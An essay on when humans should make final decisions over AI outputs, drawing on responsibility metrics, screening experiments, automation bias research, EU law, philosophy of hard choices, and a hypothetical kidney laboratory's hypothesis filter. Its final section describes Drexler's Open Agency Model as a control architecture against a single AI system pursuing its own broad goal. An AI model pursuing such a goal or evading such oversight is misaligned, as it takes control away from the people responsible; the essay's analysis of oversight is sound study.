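An organisation can give someone the final decision in her job description, but that doesn't guarantee that she affects the outcome. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) distinguishes *role responsibility*, the duties a person must answer for, from *causal responsibility*, her actual contribution to the outcome. The director has full role responsibility for the tests, but her causal responsibility could be anything from complete to zero. How much moral blame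 she would deserve if a test went wrong is a separate question.

### Measuring a person's share

Douer and Meyer measure causal responsibility with entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. If an outcome *Z* can take several values *z*, each with a probability *p*(*z*), its entropy in bits is:

*H*(*Z*) = −Σ *p*(*z*) × log₂ *p*(*z*)

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome that is certain has an entropy of 0. Let *Y* stand for everything the machine measured, calculated and recommended. *H*(*Z* | *Y*) is then the uncertainty that remains, on average, for someone who knows *Y* but not what the person will do. The person's share of the outcome is:

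share = *H*(*Z* | *Y*) / *H*(*Z*)

If the director always accepts the top-ranked hypothesis, anyone who has seen the ranking can predict her choice, so *H*(*Z* | *Y*) is 0 and her share is 0, however long she spends reading. If her choices have no connection with the machine's output, knowing the output doesn't help to predict them, and her share is 1.

Suppose a filter cuts 10,000 hypotheses to a shortlist of 50, and the laboratory's director chooses one to test. If each of the 10,000 is equally likely to end up being tested, the uncertainty about which one it will be (the entropy) is log₂ 10,000, or 13.3 bits. If she is equally likely to choose any of the 50, log₂ 50, or 5.6 bits, remain once the shortlist is known. Her share of the decision is then 5.6 / 13.3, or 42%, and the filter's is 58%. If she only ever chooses from the top five, her share falls to 17%. If the laboratory can run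 five tests instead of one and she chooses freely among the 50, her share is 35%.

These shares are much larger than the staff's share of the rejections (45 out of 9,995) because each halving of the list removes one bit of entropy, whether it cuts 10,000 hypotheses to 5,000 or two to one.

The measure doesn't reflect the quality of the person's contribution, so a director who picked from the shortlist by lottery would also have a share of 42%. It also describes a long run of decisions under stable conditions, so it can't be used to determine who made a particular decision.

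### Why a sensible person may contribute little

Douer and Meyer apply the formula to a weapon that classifies objects as targets or harmless and needs an operator's involvement before it fires. In their calculations, the operator can always overrule the machine, has some information that it lacks, and makes the best possible use of both. Her share depends mainly on how well she and the machine can each tell targets from harmless objects. It is below 20% if the machine is more than twice as good as she is by the standard measure of this ability, and close to zero if the machine is more than three times as good.

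If they are equally good, her share is between 40% and 60% when both are accurate and between 60% and 80% when both are poor. In the model, her share is the same whether she must approve each shot or can only veto it. Douer and Meyer conclude that requiring a "human in the loop" does not by itself give the human a meaningful role.

An operator may have a small share because she sensibly follows a much better judge, not because she is lazy. But her share rises if she and the machine's designers disagree about how bad each kind of mistake is. In one set of calculations, the machine was three times as good as the operator at telling objects apart. Her share was under 10% when their decision thresholds were similar, and between 40% and 50% when the thresholds differed more than tenfold.

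The better a filter matches the director's values, the less reason she has to overrule it, and the smaller her share becomes. A share near zero could therefore mean that the filter is doing what she wants or that she has stopped checking. To find out which, the laboratory would have to look at what she does when the filter makes a mistake.

### An experiment with 228 screeners

The operator in the model weighs the machine's advice perfectly, but real people don't. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) studied people doing a job much like reading a shortlist. The researchers worked with MIT Solve, which runs competitions for projects that address social problems and receives more applications than its staff can easily screen.

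The team randomly picked 48 of the 531 entries to a 2024 competition on health equity. GPT-4, a language model OpenAI has since replaced, judged each entry on five criteria. Experienced screeners considered three criteria factual, such as whether the project had reached the prototype stage. The other two were matters of opinion, including whether the entry was good enough to deserve an outside reviewer's time. GPT-4 recommended passing 20 entries and rejecting 28.

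The screeners were 72 people connected with MIT Solve, whom the team counted as experts, and 156 students and recent graduates. They could read each entry in full, with a timer counting down from two and a half minutes. Each screener worked under two of three conditions, which the team assigned at random: no AI advice, a bare recommendation on each criterion, or a recommendation with written reasons. Together they made 3,002 decisions. The figures in the table come from an earlier account of the experiment by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, *The Narrative AI Advantage?*

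| | No advice | Recommendation only | Recommendation with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entries that screeners passed | 68% | 62% | 57% |
| Agreement with the AI, all entries | 54% | 73% | 75% |
| Agreement when the AI recommended passing | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Agreement when the AI recommended rejecting on facts | 59% | 82% | 79% |
| Agreement when the AI recommended rejecting on opinion | 24% | 44% | 56% |

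The first column shows how often people agreed with the AI without seeing its advice. Seeing the advice raised agreement by about 20 percentage points. Adding reasons made a clear difference only when the AI rejected an entry on a matter of opinion, raising agreement by another 12 points. Experts responded to rejections much as the other screeners did.

One explanation is that a screener can check a factual claim against the application, but has nothing to check an opinion against. The team's records of mouse clicks fit this explanation. Among screeners who saw reasons for a factual rejection, those who clicked around the application more often were likelier to overrule the AI. However, the team did not control how much anyone clicked, so screeners who already disagreed with the AI may have clicked more to look for evidence.

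Agreeing with the AI more often could improve decisions if the AI was right. Lane and colleagues compared the decisions with in-depth expert evaluations and found that both groups with AI advice did better than people working alone. Adding written reasons did not improve decisions further, and may have led screeners to reject more of the promising but unconventional entries. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, describes a later, more negative version of the research, in which recommendations without reasons improved decisions but recommendations with reasons did not. The reasons also substantially increased the number of entries that screeners rejected but an expert panel would have kept.

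Even so, the screeners were still making decisions themselves. Applying Douer and Meyer's formula to the agreement rates puts the screeners' share of the decision at roughly 80% with either kind of advice, though some of that reflects differences between screeners rather than careful judgement.

The kidney laboratory's director is in a weaker position than MIT Solve's screeners, who could read the entries that the AI recommended rejecting. Even when shown the AI's reasons, the screeners passed these entries about 35% of the time. If the AI had removed all 28 beforehand, as a filter does, they could not have passed any of them.

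### Trusting the machine too much

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's advice without checking it against other evidence. Adensamer, Gsenger and Klausner (2021), in *Computer Says No*, distinguish it from *complacency*, which is failing to monitor a machine closely because it seems to be working. In one laboratory study they cite, a fault-diagnosis system worked well for a while and then gave wrong advice, and every participant was complacent to some degree. A director who approves a bad hypothesis because it ranks first shows automation bias, while one who never asks what the filter discarded is complacent.

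Recent experiments with chatbots suggest that the bias can be strong. Constantin (2026), in *Wharton researchers coined 'cognitive surrender'*, reports a study in which people accepted wrong AI answers 80% of the time. IBM's *Why wrong AI advice makes people more certain* describes experiments, not yet peer reviewed, in which participants answered questions about small visual details in films. Participants without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while those who could consult an AI declined 6%. Across the experiments, accuracy was 27.5% without AI and 9.2% with it.

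The researchers chose questions that the AI nearly always got wrong, so the drop in accuracy doesn't measure what would happen in ordinary use. The change in people's willingness to say "I don't know" is more relevant to a shortlist. The director can decide that none of the 50 hypotheses deserves a test and ask for a new list, but a confident ranking may make her less likely to do so. The effect also occurred when the advice appeared automatically, as ranks on a shortlist do. Small payments for right answers and penalties for wrong ones made people more cautious but didn't eliminate the effect.

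A better filter may make the problem worse. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* warns managers that more reliable AI makes it harder to motivate people to oversee it. For example, a careful reader who checks 50 shortlisted hypotheses each round will find ten serious flaws per round if one in five hypotheses has one, and can see that her work is worthwhile. If the rate falls to one in 500, she will find one flaw every ten rounds, and will probably have stopped looking by then.

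### Overruling the machine too much

People also reject advice they should have followed. Adensamer and colleagues describe employees who avoid a decision system whenever they can and rely on their own judgement, sometimes after managers introduced the system without consulting them.

In the earlier example, the expert judges 55% of pairs correctly and the filter judges 65% correctly. If the expert overrules the filter in half of their disagreements, chosen at random, the final choices will be right 60% of the time, which is better than the expert alone but worse than the filter alone. Her overrides improve on the filter's choices only if more than half of them are right, so she should overrule it only when she has a particular reason to, such as knowing about a failed experiment that nobody published.

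Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of more than 100 experimental studies. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. The combination tended to outperform both when people were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

Most of those studies used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, which produces text and images, using 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. But in the 171 results that also covered the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. That gap was slightly larger than in the older studies.

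AI agents did nearly all the searching, reading and data extraction for the new analysis, and people made only small checks on their work. The studies also varied widely, so the average may not hold for any particular task. Nor do the findings justify removing the director of the kidney laboratory, because the studies scored performance on set tasks, and such scores cannot show that she is wrong to care more about patients with a rare form of the disease.

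Vaccaro and colleagues also found that people gained more from AI when it explained its output, which seems to contradict the MIT Solve result. Their analysis compared experiments that differed in many other ways, while in the MIT Solve experiment Lane and colleagues randomly varied the reasons within one screening task. The MIT Solve experiment is better evidence for how people read a shortlist under time pressure.

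Overrides can also defeat values that an organisation chose deliberately. *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making* (Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues, 2024) considers an employment service whose leaders pick an algorithm to serve certain social goals, while caseworkers make the final decisions about job seekers. In a test on a standard dataset, the final decision-maker had a significant effect on the results even when limited to a few overrides. In the laboratory, staff might similarly agree to reserve places on the shortlist for long shots, but a cautious director might then choose five safe hypotheses every round. She would be making a difference, but by overriding what her colleagues had agreed.

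### What the law counts as a decision

European courts have had to rule on when a computer's output counts as a decision. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. A company might hope to avoid the restriction by having an employee approve each result.

The EU Court of Justice considered a similar question in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21). A lender had turned down a woman after receiving information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked the agency how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions. In December 2023, the court ruled that producing such a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the agency would not have to explain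 the score because it had decided nothing, and the lender could not explain it because it didn't know the method.

The Court looked at how closely the outcome follows the score, which is similar to what Douer and Meyer measure. Suppose a lender accepts 95% of applicants with good scores and refuses 95% of those with bad ones, and the two groups are equally large. By Douer and Meyer's measure, the lender's share of the outcome is about 29%, even though its employees sign every letter. The Court did not set a percentage at which reliance becomes strong.

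By this test, the kidney filter's 9,950 discards look like automated decisions, since nobody does anything more before they take effect. The choice of five from the remaining 50 could also count as automated, depending on how strongly the director relies on the ranks. The GDPR protects people, not hypotheses, so the ruling wouldn't apply to her choice, but it could apply to a similar filter that shortlisted job applicants.

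Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to build high-risk AI systems, such as those for credit scoring or recruitment, so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse that output. Under the article, they should also remain aware of automation bias.

Article 14's requirements concern what the overseer is able to do. If a director could reverse any ranking but never does, the system might comply fully, but a court following SCHUFA could still conclude that the machine had decided.

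The oversight duty has not yet taken effect. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that amendments in July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, including credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

The Act also excludes AI systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research, so it wouldn't cover a filter that the kidney laboratory built for its own research. A commercial filter sold for many purposes might not qualify for this exclusion, but the Act doesn't list ranking hypotheses as a high-risk use. If the laboratory wants the director's choice to be more than a formality, it will have to ensure that itself.

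### Judging before seeing the rank

The simplest change is to hide the ranks at first. The director would see the 50 hypotheses in random order, without scores, and mark the ten she finds most promising. She would then see the ranks and could revise her choices before picking five. She would still have all the filter's information, and the extra step would take little time.

Her first choices also give the laboratory a record of what she would have chosen without the ranks. Someone who marked ten at random would include one of the filter's top five on average. If she marks only one of them and then approves all five after seeing the ranks, the ranks have determined the outcome. If this happens every round, the staff should ask her what changed her mind.

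Several of MIT Solve's screeners suggested this arrangement in interviews after the experiment, but Lane and colleagues did not test it. The closest trial was about generating ideas, not judging them. *Starting an idea without AI changed employees' sense of ownership* (Market Business News) describes an experiment with 403 H&M employees. Some used GPT-4o throughout, some started with it and finished alone, and some started alone and then used it. Working alone for part of the task made people feel more strongly that the final idea was theirs, particularly when they had come up with the first idea themselves. The trial did not show that the ideas were better, so it supports judging first only indirectly.

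Hiding the ranks cannot bring back anything the filter has already discarded.

### Showing the cut-off

A shortlist of exactly 50 makes the difference between the 50th and 51st hypotheses look more important than it is. In the bell-curve model, with a correlation of 0.35 between score and worth, their scores typically differ by less than a hundredth of a standard deviation. The next 50 hypotheses are nearly as good as the shortlist, with an average worth of 0.85 compared with 1.01. A hypothesis picked at random from ranks 51 to 100 would be better than one picked at random from the top 50 about 45% of the time.

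The director could learn this from a single page beside the shortlist. It could show the score at the cut-off, the number of hypotheses just below it and the titles of those that came closest. It could also include a few random discards as a check on the filter, and the number of hypotheses each constraint removed. If the rule about testing in mice removed 3,000, she can ask whether that was intended.

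For each discarded hypothesis, the page should show the person choosing facts she can check, such as which constraint it failed or which paper contradicts it. The MIT Solve experiment suggests that a fluent paragraph on why the hypothesis is uninteresting would mainly persuade her to agree.

Showing people what a score penalises can lead them to overrule it for moral reasons. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) had participants act as lenders using an AI's predictions of loan default. When explanations showed that the AI penalised non-White or female borrowers, participants were more likely to overrule recommendations that would have maximised profit.

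However, when their bonuses depended on repayment, participants asked for the predictions but avoided the explanations. The director may be under similar pressure if her funding depends on quick successes, because looking at the discards could give her a reason to choose a slower project. Showing the page automatically would be safer than leaving it behind a button. Chan's experiment concerned loans, so the laboratory would still need to find out whether its staff use the information.

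### Sending doubtful cases to a person

A shortlist gives people the hypotheses the filter ranks highest, whereas a *deferral rule* gives them the cases where the filter's own decision is most likely to be a serious mistake. The basic idea goes back to C. K. Chow's 1970 analysis of pattern-recognition systems that could decline to classify an unclear item.

As before, *p* is the probability that a hypothesis is good, and *A* and *R* are the costs of a false acceptance and a false rejection. Let *h* be the cost of referring the hypothesis to a person, including her time and the mistakes she will still make. The filter should refer it when both of its own options would cost more than that:

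(1 − *p*) × *A* > *h* and *p* × *R* > *h*

Suppose *A* is 1, *R* is 20 and *h* is 0.4. The filter then discards hypotheses with a probability below 0.02, keeps those above 0.6 and refers the rest to the staff. In the kidney laboratory, it could easily refer more than a thousand. The staff can reduce the number by raising *h* to reflect how scarce their time is, which narrows the range around the ordinary cut-off of 0.048. Because they can run only five tests, they would also need to apply the same idea to the ranking by reading the hypotheses that have a real chance of moving into or out of the top five.

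Vaccaro and colleagues found some support for dividing the work between people and AI. Combinations in which each handled different parts of a task did better than other combinations, relative both to people alone and to whichever of the two performed better alone. They call this finding exploratory because those experiments may also have differed from the rest in other ways. Wharton gives managers similar advice, saying that people can check AI with less effort when they know which tasks it is likely to fail at.

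Lane and colleagues suggest letting the model screen entries on factual criteria and leaving matters of opinion to people. That would save time, but unaided screeners passed 41% of the entries that GPT-4 marked for rejection on factual grounds. An organisation should check whether the screeners or GPT-4 were right about those entries before it divides the work this way.

The rule also depends on the filter estimating its own uncertainty accurately. If it gives an unfamiliar mechanism a probability of 0.001 when the right figure is 0.1, it will discard the hypothesis without referring it to anyone. A director who reads only referred cases will never see this kind of error, so the laboratory still needs to check some discarded hypotheses at random.

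Doubt about values needs a different rule from doubt about facts, because the facts can be clear when it is unclear how much the staff would care. For example, it may be unclear whether a ten-year delay in dialysis counts as stopping the disease. The filter could score such a hypothesis both ways and refer it to the staff if only one of the scores would put it on the shortlist. If 200 hypotheses depend on the same question, the staff can decide once how to count a ten-year delay, and the filter can rescore them without the staff having to read them all.

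## Why should a person make the final judgement, and what speaks against it?

The laboratory's filter refers doubtful cases to the staff because its builders assume that people should settle them. Accuracy alone doesn't justify this, because a laboratory that cared only about successful tests would let the filter overrule the expert if it predicted test results better than she did. The main reasons for giving a person the final judgement must therefore be other ones, and some of them support less human control than they first seem to.

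### People are the authority on what they value

One argument starts from where human values come from:

1. A filter applies human values only if people actually hold those values.
2. A machine can estimate what people value, but only people can confirm that the estimate is right.
3. Therefore, people have to confirm the filter's values at some point.

The argument for leaving the final judgement to a person is hard to reject because it is close to true by definition. If no patient, doctor or scientist would accept a ranking even after careful thought, it makes little sense to call it a ranking by human values. But people can have the authority to make the final judgement and still be bad at stating their values.

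The weak point in the argument is the phrase "at some point". The staff could endorse the filter's criteria once a year and let the filter choose every test in between. This would satisfy the conclusion, even though nobody would make a final judgement on any hypothesis.

A more radical reply is that the system could predict the staff's verdict, so they wouldn't need to meet. A committee's decision depends on what its members know and care about, and a good enough model could forecast that decision. It might even forecast what they would decide if they were rested and fully briefed. But somebody would still have to compare the forecasts with real verdicts to check their accuracy. And even an accurate opinion poll doesn't replace an election, because voters are entitled to choose. It would take a separate argument to show that anyone in a laboratory has a similar entitlement.

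Endorsing the criteria is enough only if the staff understand what they are endorsing. A rule can sound sensible and still remove good hypotheses, as the rule about testing in mice did, so the staff would need to see examples of hypotheses the criteria keep and remove. On this argument, people must therefore supervise the filter's values but need not pick the five tests.

### Choices that no score can settle

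Ruth Chang, a philosopher at Oxford, argues that some options cannot be ranked, even by someone who knows everything relevant about them. Chang (2017), in *Hard Choices*, gives the example of choosing between lemon sorbet and apple pie only by which tastes better at that moment. If neither does, she tests whether they are equally good with the *small improvement argument*, which adds whipped cream to make the pie tastier. If the plain pie and the sorbet were exactly equal, the pie with cream would have to taste better than the sorbet. But a person could still reasonably find that neither tastes better, in which case the plain pie and the sorbet were not equal.

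Chang calls such options *on a par*. They are in the same range of value overall but good in very different ways, and the difference between them favours neither. Options can also be on a par when the stakes are higher, as in a choice between severe pain for a week and a moderate headache for a year. Some philosophers, including John Broome, instead think it is indeterminate which option is better.

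When options are on a par, the facts favour neither, but Chang argues that a person can create a new reason to choose one by committing to it. Someone torn between law and philosophy can commit herself to the intellectual excitement of philosophy, which gives her a new reason to choose it. Cherwell's *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interview in an Oxford student newspaper, reports her view that no machine can make that commitment for us. If some choices need a commitment that machines can't make for us, people have to make those choices.

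Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, explains why a score cannot represent parity. Machine learning measures success with a single number, and two numbers are either equal or one is larger. People's choices don't reveal parity either. If Alice picks pie over sorbet, an observer who assumes that she ranks everything will conclude that she thinks the pie is at least as good, although she may think the two are on a par. A reward model would make the same mistake with a director's choice between two hypotheses. It would record a preference and raise the scores of hypotheses like the chosen one.

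One reply is that a system can recognise many of these cases without a single score. Suppose hypothesis A scores 8 for its benefit to patients with the common form of the kidney disease and 3 for the rare form, while hypothesis B scores 3 and 8. The staff think the common form deserves between 40% and 60% of the weight. At 40%, B leads by 6.0 to 5.0, and at 60%, A leads by the same margin. If A's 8 rises to 8.5, its total improves at every weight in that range, but B still leads by 6.0 to 5.2 at 40%, which is the same pattern as the pie with cream. A program can detect that neither hypothesis wins at every acceptable weight and refer the pair to the staff. Chang distinguishes parity from uncertainty about weights, but the program would flag the pair in either case.

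Chang's team is working on systems that flag hard choices. *The Parity Model*, from Oxford's Faculty of Law, describes recruitment as one possible use. The system would ask a hiring committee to choose between two very different candidates, then use its answer to shape later decisions. The project is small, lasting one year and using simplified models. Goodman also accepts that once people have committed to one of several definitions of fairness that are on a par, a machine can apply it. So parity limits what a score should decide, but it doesn't require a person to compare every pair.

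Another reply is that the human choice may be arbitrary. If neither hypothesis is better, a coin toss can't pick a worse one. Chang argues in *Human in the Loop!* that tossing a coin is permissible when someone is uncertain or can't compare the options at all, but never in a hard choice. A University of Oxford discussion of her work gives a reason for this in the case of medical treatment for children. By deliberating and choosing, people acknowledge the special importance of the values at stake, such as relieving suffering and supporting life. In the Cherwell interview, Chang compares a machine that settles hard choices to well-meaning parents who pick their child's career, spouse and city. The choices needn't be bad, but they make the child into the person the parents wanted.

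This is convincing when people are deciding how to live, but a laboratory director is deciding how to spend other people's money on research into other people's kidney disease. In Chang's account, a person makes a commitment alone, and it creates reasons for that person. The director's commitment to patients with the rare form may give her a reason to favour them, but patients with the common form could fairly ask why it should count against them, and they might prefer a coin toss. The argument shows that somebody needs the standing to choose, but it doesn't show that the director has it.

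### Judgement and calculation

In the 1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, a chatbot that imitated a psychotherapist. He was disturbed that some people thought such programs could one day treat patients. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he distinguished deciding, which a program can do by calculation, from choosing, which takes judgement. He concluded that computers ought not to do some tasks, whether or not they can.

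Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist, made a similar distinction in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He calls what computers do *reckoning*, which means processing representations, often extremely well. *Judgement* also requires a commitment to the world they represent, so that it matters to the judge whether she is right. For example, a filter may reckon that a compound deserves 9 out of 10 for safety, and a director exercises judgement if a nagging doubt about that score leads her to reopen the file.

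The argument for a human judge is that some decisions call for judgement and machines can only reckon. The strongest objection is that patients need good choices, whether or not the chooser cares. If a machine picked the same five hypotheses as a wise director, the patients would be no worse off. Language models have improved greatly since Smith's book, but better performance doesn't settle whether a machine cares about anything. Caring is therefore a poor test of which decisions to hand over to machines.

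The distinction is more useful as a warning about unfamiliar cases, where somebody who cares whether a score matches reality may notice when it doesn't. It doesn't favour people in general, because a director who approves the top five without reading them isn't exercising judgement either.

### Who answers for a bad choice?

Tan (2025), in *The Mirage of Autonomous AI Scientists*, describes science as a problem of allocating limited time, money and attention. Deciding what to test depends on goals and values, and Tan argues that scientists can't leave it to a machine:

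1. Somebody must answer for the money that a laboratory spends and the harm that it may cause.
2. Nobody can hold a machine accountable.
3. Therefore, a person must make the choice.

Tan has an interest in this conclusion, having built Hypogenic.ai, a platform where scientists rate and select research ideas. The conclusion also doesn't follow from the premises as stated, because people and institutions can be responsible for choices they didn't make. A drug company is responsible for tablets that a machine pressed, and the laboratory could be responsible for tests that its filter chose. The premises show only that somebody must accept responsibility before the tests begin.

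Putting a person's name on the decision can even make accountability worse. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, but in this case blaming the nearest person protects the technology.

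One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots lost control. The pilots were not solely to blame, because automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand in such conditions.

The director could end up in a similar position if a shortlisted compound harmed volunteers and the filter had missed a paper reporting the danger. She would get the blame because she signed the approval, although she had three minutes for each hypothesis and no reason to look for that paper.

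In a 2022 paper, Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms. He argued that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies expect, so the policies make flawed algorithms look acceptable and help the agencies and companies behind those algorithms avoid responsibility. He would instead require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to provide evidence that the planned oversight works.

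Better records could show whether a person really made the decision. Schaffner and Torgler (2026), in *AI shifts scientific excellence from output to judgement*, want researchers to record important choices as they make them, including rejected alternatives and cases where a person overruled the machine. Because AI can write plausible justifications, they also recommend examining how researchers respond to changed assumptions, contradictory evidence and failed replications. If the director can explain what evidence would have changed her mind, rather than only repeat the filter's summary, she probably made the decision herself.

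### Is there a right to a human decision?

People may feel entitled to have a person decide about them even if a machine makes fewer mistakes. *Hardwiring Hercules?* (Cox, 2026) examines this claimed right, mainly as it applies in court. Hercules is the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's imaginary ideal judge.

One argument for the right to a human decision is that people are owed an explanation that matches how the decision was really made, which an opaque machine can't give. Cox replies that a conscientious human judge often can't give one either. A judge who is unsure which legal theory is correct may rule for the plaintiff because ruling the other way would be a terrible mistake if the less likely theory were true. Her written opinion may give good reasons for the ruling but leave this one out.

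Legal scholars including Aziz Huq and Cary Coglianese make what Cox calls the *Better Decision Argument* against the right to a human decision. People who ask for a human decision want fairness, accuracy and respect, but human officials can be biased, careless and cold. On this view, people are entitled to the better decision, whether a person or a machine makes it. People also design the machine and choose its rules, so the real disagreement is about when people should take part.

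Cox objects that this assumes we know what "better" means. Somebody who knows all the facts can still be unsure what she ought to do, which philosophers call *normative uncertainty*. Designers usually respond by picking the most plausible set of values and building it in. Cox argues that this is irrational, because if the chosen values allow either of two rulings and a rival set allows only one of them, the machine may choose the ruling that the rival set forbids, even though both sets allow the other.

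Building in one moral theory also ignores how bad a mistake would be. Suppose the laboratory's staff are 90% sure that they may test a compound on patients who are too ill to consent, with their families' permission, but think there is a 10% chance that this is seriously wrong. If needlessly refusing the test is a mistake of size 1 and wrongly running it is a mistake of size 100, the expected size of the mistake is 0.1 × 100 = 10 for running the test and 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for refusing it. A filter built on the 90% view would still approve the test. The calculation assumes that both moral views measure mistakes on the same scale, and Cox warns that they may not.

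Cox's objection is strong against a machine with one fixed set of values but weaker against one that takes several sets into account. She herself discusses AI systems that are uncertain about their objectives and ask people questions. She asks what *scope of choice* suits each activity, meaning how much to settle at once, and doesn't conclude that a person must always decide. A self-driving car needs general rules because there is no time to debate, even if a rule such as not swerving for squirrels works badly for kangaroos. A court may do better to decide case by case, since a new case can reveal a consideration that nobody had thought of.

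In the laboratory, any right to have a person make the final judgement would belong to people, because discarding a hypothesis does not wrong the hypothesis. Patients who might join a trial and taxpayers who pay for it could more plausibly claim that right, but they might benefit more from a say in the criteria than from a scientist's approval of each test.

### Someone who can say no

Every filter makes errors that its builders don't know about. A person who sees its choices before anyone acts on them may catch some of these errors, so she should be able to reject any of those choices. This argument from correction doesn't require any claim about rights or commitment, but it does depend on how well she judges which choices to reject.

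Suppose a share *q* of the actions that the filter approves would be harmful, each causing a net loss of *H*. The rest would each bring a benefit of *B*. The reviewer stops a share *c* of the harmful actions and wrongly stops a share *f* of the good ones. Before counting the cost of her time, her veto helps if:

*q* × *c* × *H* > (1 − *q*) × *f* × *B*

Suppose 1 proposed action in 100 is harmful, and a person with a veto stops half of the harmful actions and a tenth of the good ones. Her veto is worthwhile only if the harm from a harmful action is at least about 20 times the benefit of a good one. A bad test on cells in a dish may waste only a few weeks, so her veto would probably lose more than it saved. In a trial that could kill volunteers, the harm could easily be large enough to justify the veto.

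A human reviewer may also reject a discovery that the filter would have discarded. In 1982, Dan Shechtman saw a diffraction pattern with fivefold symmetry, which in theory no periodic crystal could produce. Bisht and colleagues think a statistical model would probably have discarded the result as inconsistent with everything in its training data. But other scientists were also hostile to it for several years, and Shechtman did not receive the Nobel Prize until 29 years after the discovery.

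Human review also takes time, and rivals may not wait. The delay matters more when the other steps are fast. If the director spends two and a half hours on the shortlist and the tests take three months, she adds about 0.1% to the schedule. If a computer can run each test in one minute, a rival without a reviewer could finish 150 tests while she reads. Competition is therefore a weak reason to drop human review in slow laboratory work and a much stronger one in computing. Even there, if every rival drops the review, all of them lose its protection. This is a reason for common rules, which one laboratory can't impose on its own.

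### A proof, a disease and a virus

On these arguments, people have very little authority to judge whether a machine-checked proof is correct. Bisht and colleagues point out that a proof assistant either verifies a result or returns a detailed error report within seconds. A mathematician who overruled it on whether one step follows from another would almost always be wrong, and the question involves no competing values.

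She does need to check that the formal statement means what its author intended. In Lean, subtraction on the natural numbers never goes below zero, so 2 − 5 equals 0, and a careless translation can lead to a valid proof of the wrong theorem. She has authority on this question because she knows what the author meant, and she doesn't need to recheck the proof.

The choice of which disease mechanism to fund is more mixed. Suppose the kidney laboratory can afford to study only one of two mechanisms, either inflammation, which affects many older patients, or a faulty protein that causes a rare childhood form of the disease. The director has no special ability to judge how likely each explanation is to be true, and the specialists who tried to predict the results of AI research did no better than chance. But someone has to decide which patients to help first, and the two options may well be on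 a par.

A machine is also likely to take into account only part of what matters. Bisht and colleagues warn of the *McNamara fallacy*, which means measuring what is easy to measure and treating everything else as unimportant. They cite Hao and colleagues' analysis of 41.3 million papers, which found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as others, but that AI adoption was associated with a fall of almost 5% in the range of topics studied. A filter could similarly favour hypotheses about inflammation because more data exist on it.

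The choice is fairly easy to reverse, which weakens the argument from correction. If the inflammation project fails, the laboratory loses money and perhaps two years, but it can still study the protein. Together, the arguments support leaving the priorities to people, including patients, and letting the machine estimate the odds.

Suppose instead that the hypothesized cause is a virus, and the best test would make it better at infecting human kidney cells. If the virus escaped, it could harm people who never agreed to the risk, and nobody could undo the release. A human veto is much easier to justify here. With the earlier figures, even a reviewer who stopped only a tenth of the harmful experiments would be worth having once the harm reached about 100 times the benefit.

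However, this argument only supports letting a person refuse experiments, not letting her approve whatever she likes. Suppose the machine would wrongly approve 10% of dangerous experiments and a safety officer would wrongly approve 30%, with independent errors. If both must approve, 3% of dangerous experiments get through. If the officer can overrule the machine's refusals as well as its approvals, 30% do. Requiring both approvals would probably let through more than 3% in practice, because people tend to follow a machine's advice.

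The director also has no right to accept the risk on the neighbours' behalf. In 2012, after two teams made bird flu viruses that could spread between ferrets, influenza researchers paused such work for about a year while governments and outside experts debated the danger. The arguments for human authority are strongest for an experiment like this, but they support giving the decision to public bodies more than to the scientist who wants the result.

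### Machines propose, people choose

The engineer Eric Drexler, best known for his early work on nanotechnology, has proposed an architecture that builds in a division between assessing plans and choosing them. People often imagine advanced AI as a single agent that forms a goal, makes a plan and carries it out. In *The Open Agency Model* (2023), Drexler suggests dividing the work among separate systems and people, much as an organisation does:

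- Several models propose alternative plans.
- Other models predict the results of each plan and look for faults.
- People compare the plans and assessments, then choose.
- Further systems carry out the chosen plan as limited tasks, under monitoring.

None of these systems needs a broad, lasting goal of its own. Bengio and colleagues' proposed Scientist AI would only answer questions. An open agency would also act, but on plans that people had chosen.

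The kidney laboratory could use this arrangement to choose a mechanism. Some models would propose research programmes, others would estimate each programme's cost, risk and chance of success, and a panel of staff and patients would pick one. For the virus experiment, an outside body would choose instead, and any assessor that found a serious danger could block the plan before the vote.

The arrangement gives people a choice but can't ensure that it is a meaningful one. If the proposing models offer five versions of the inflammation project, the panel can't choose the project on the childhood disease. Several assessors help only if they make different mistakes, which AI agents often don't. Separating the roles protects better against one system pursuing its own goal than against a mistake that all the assessors share.
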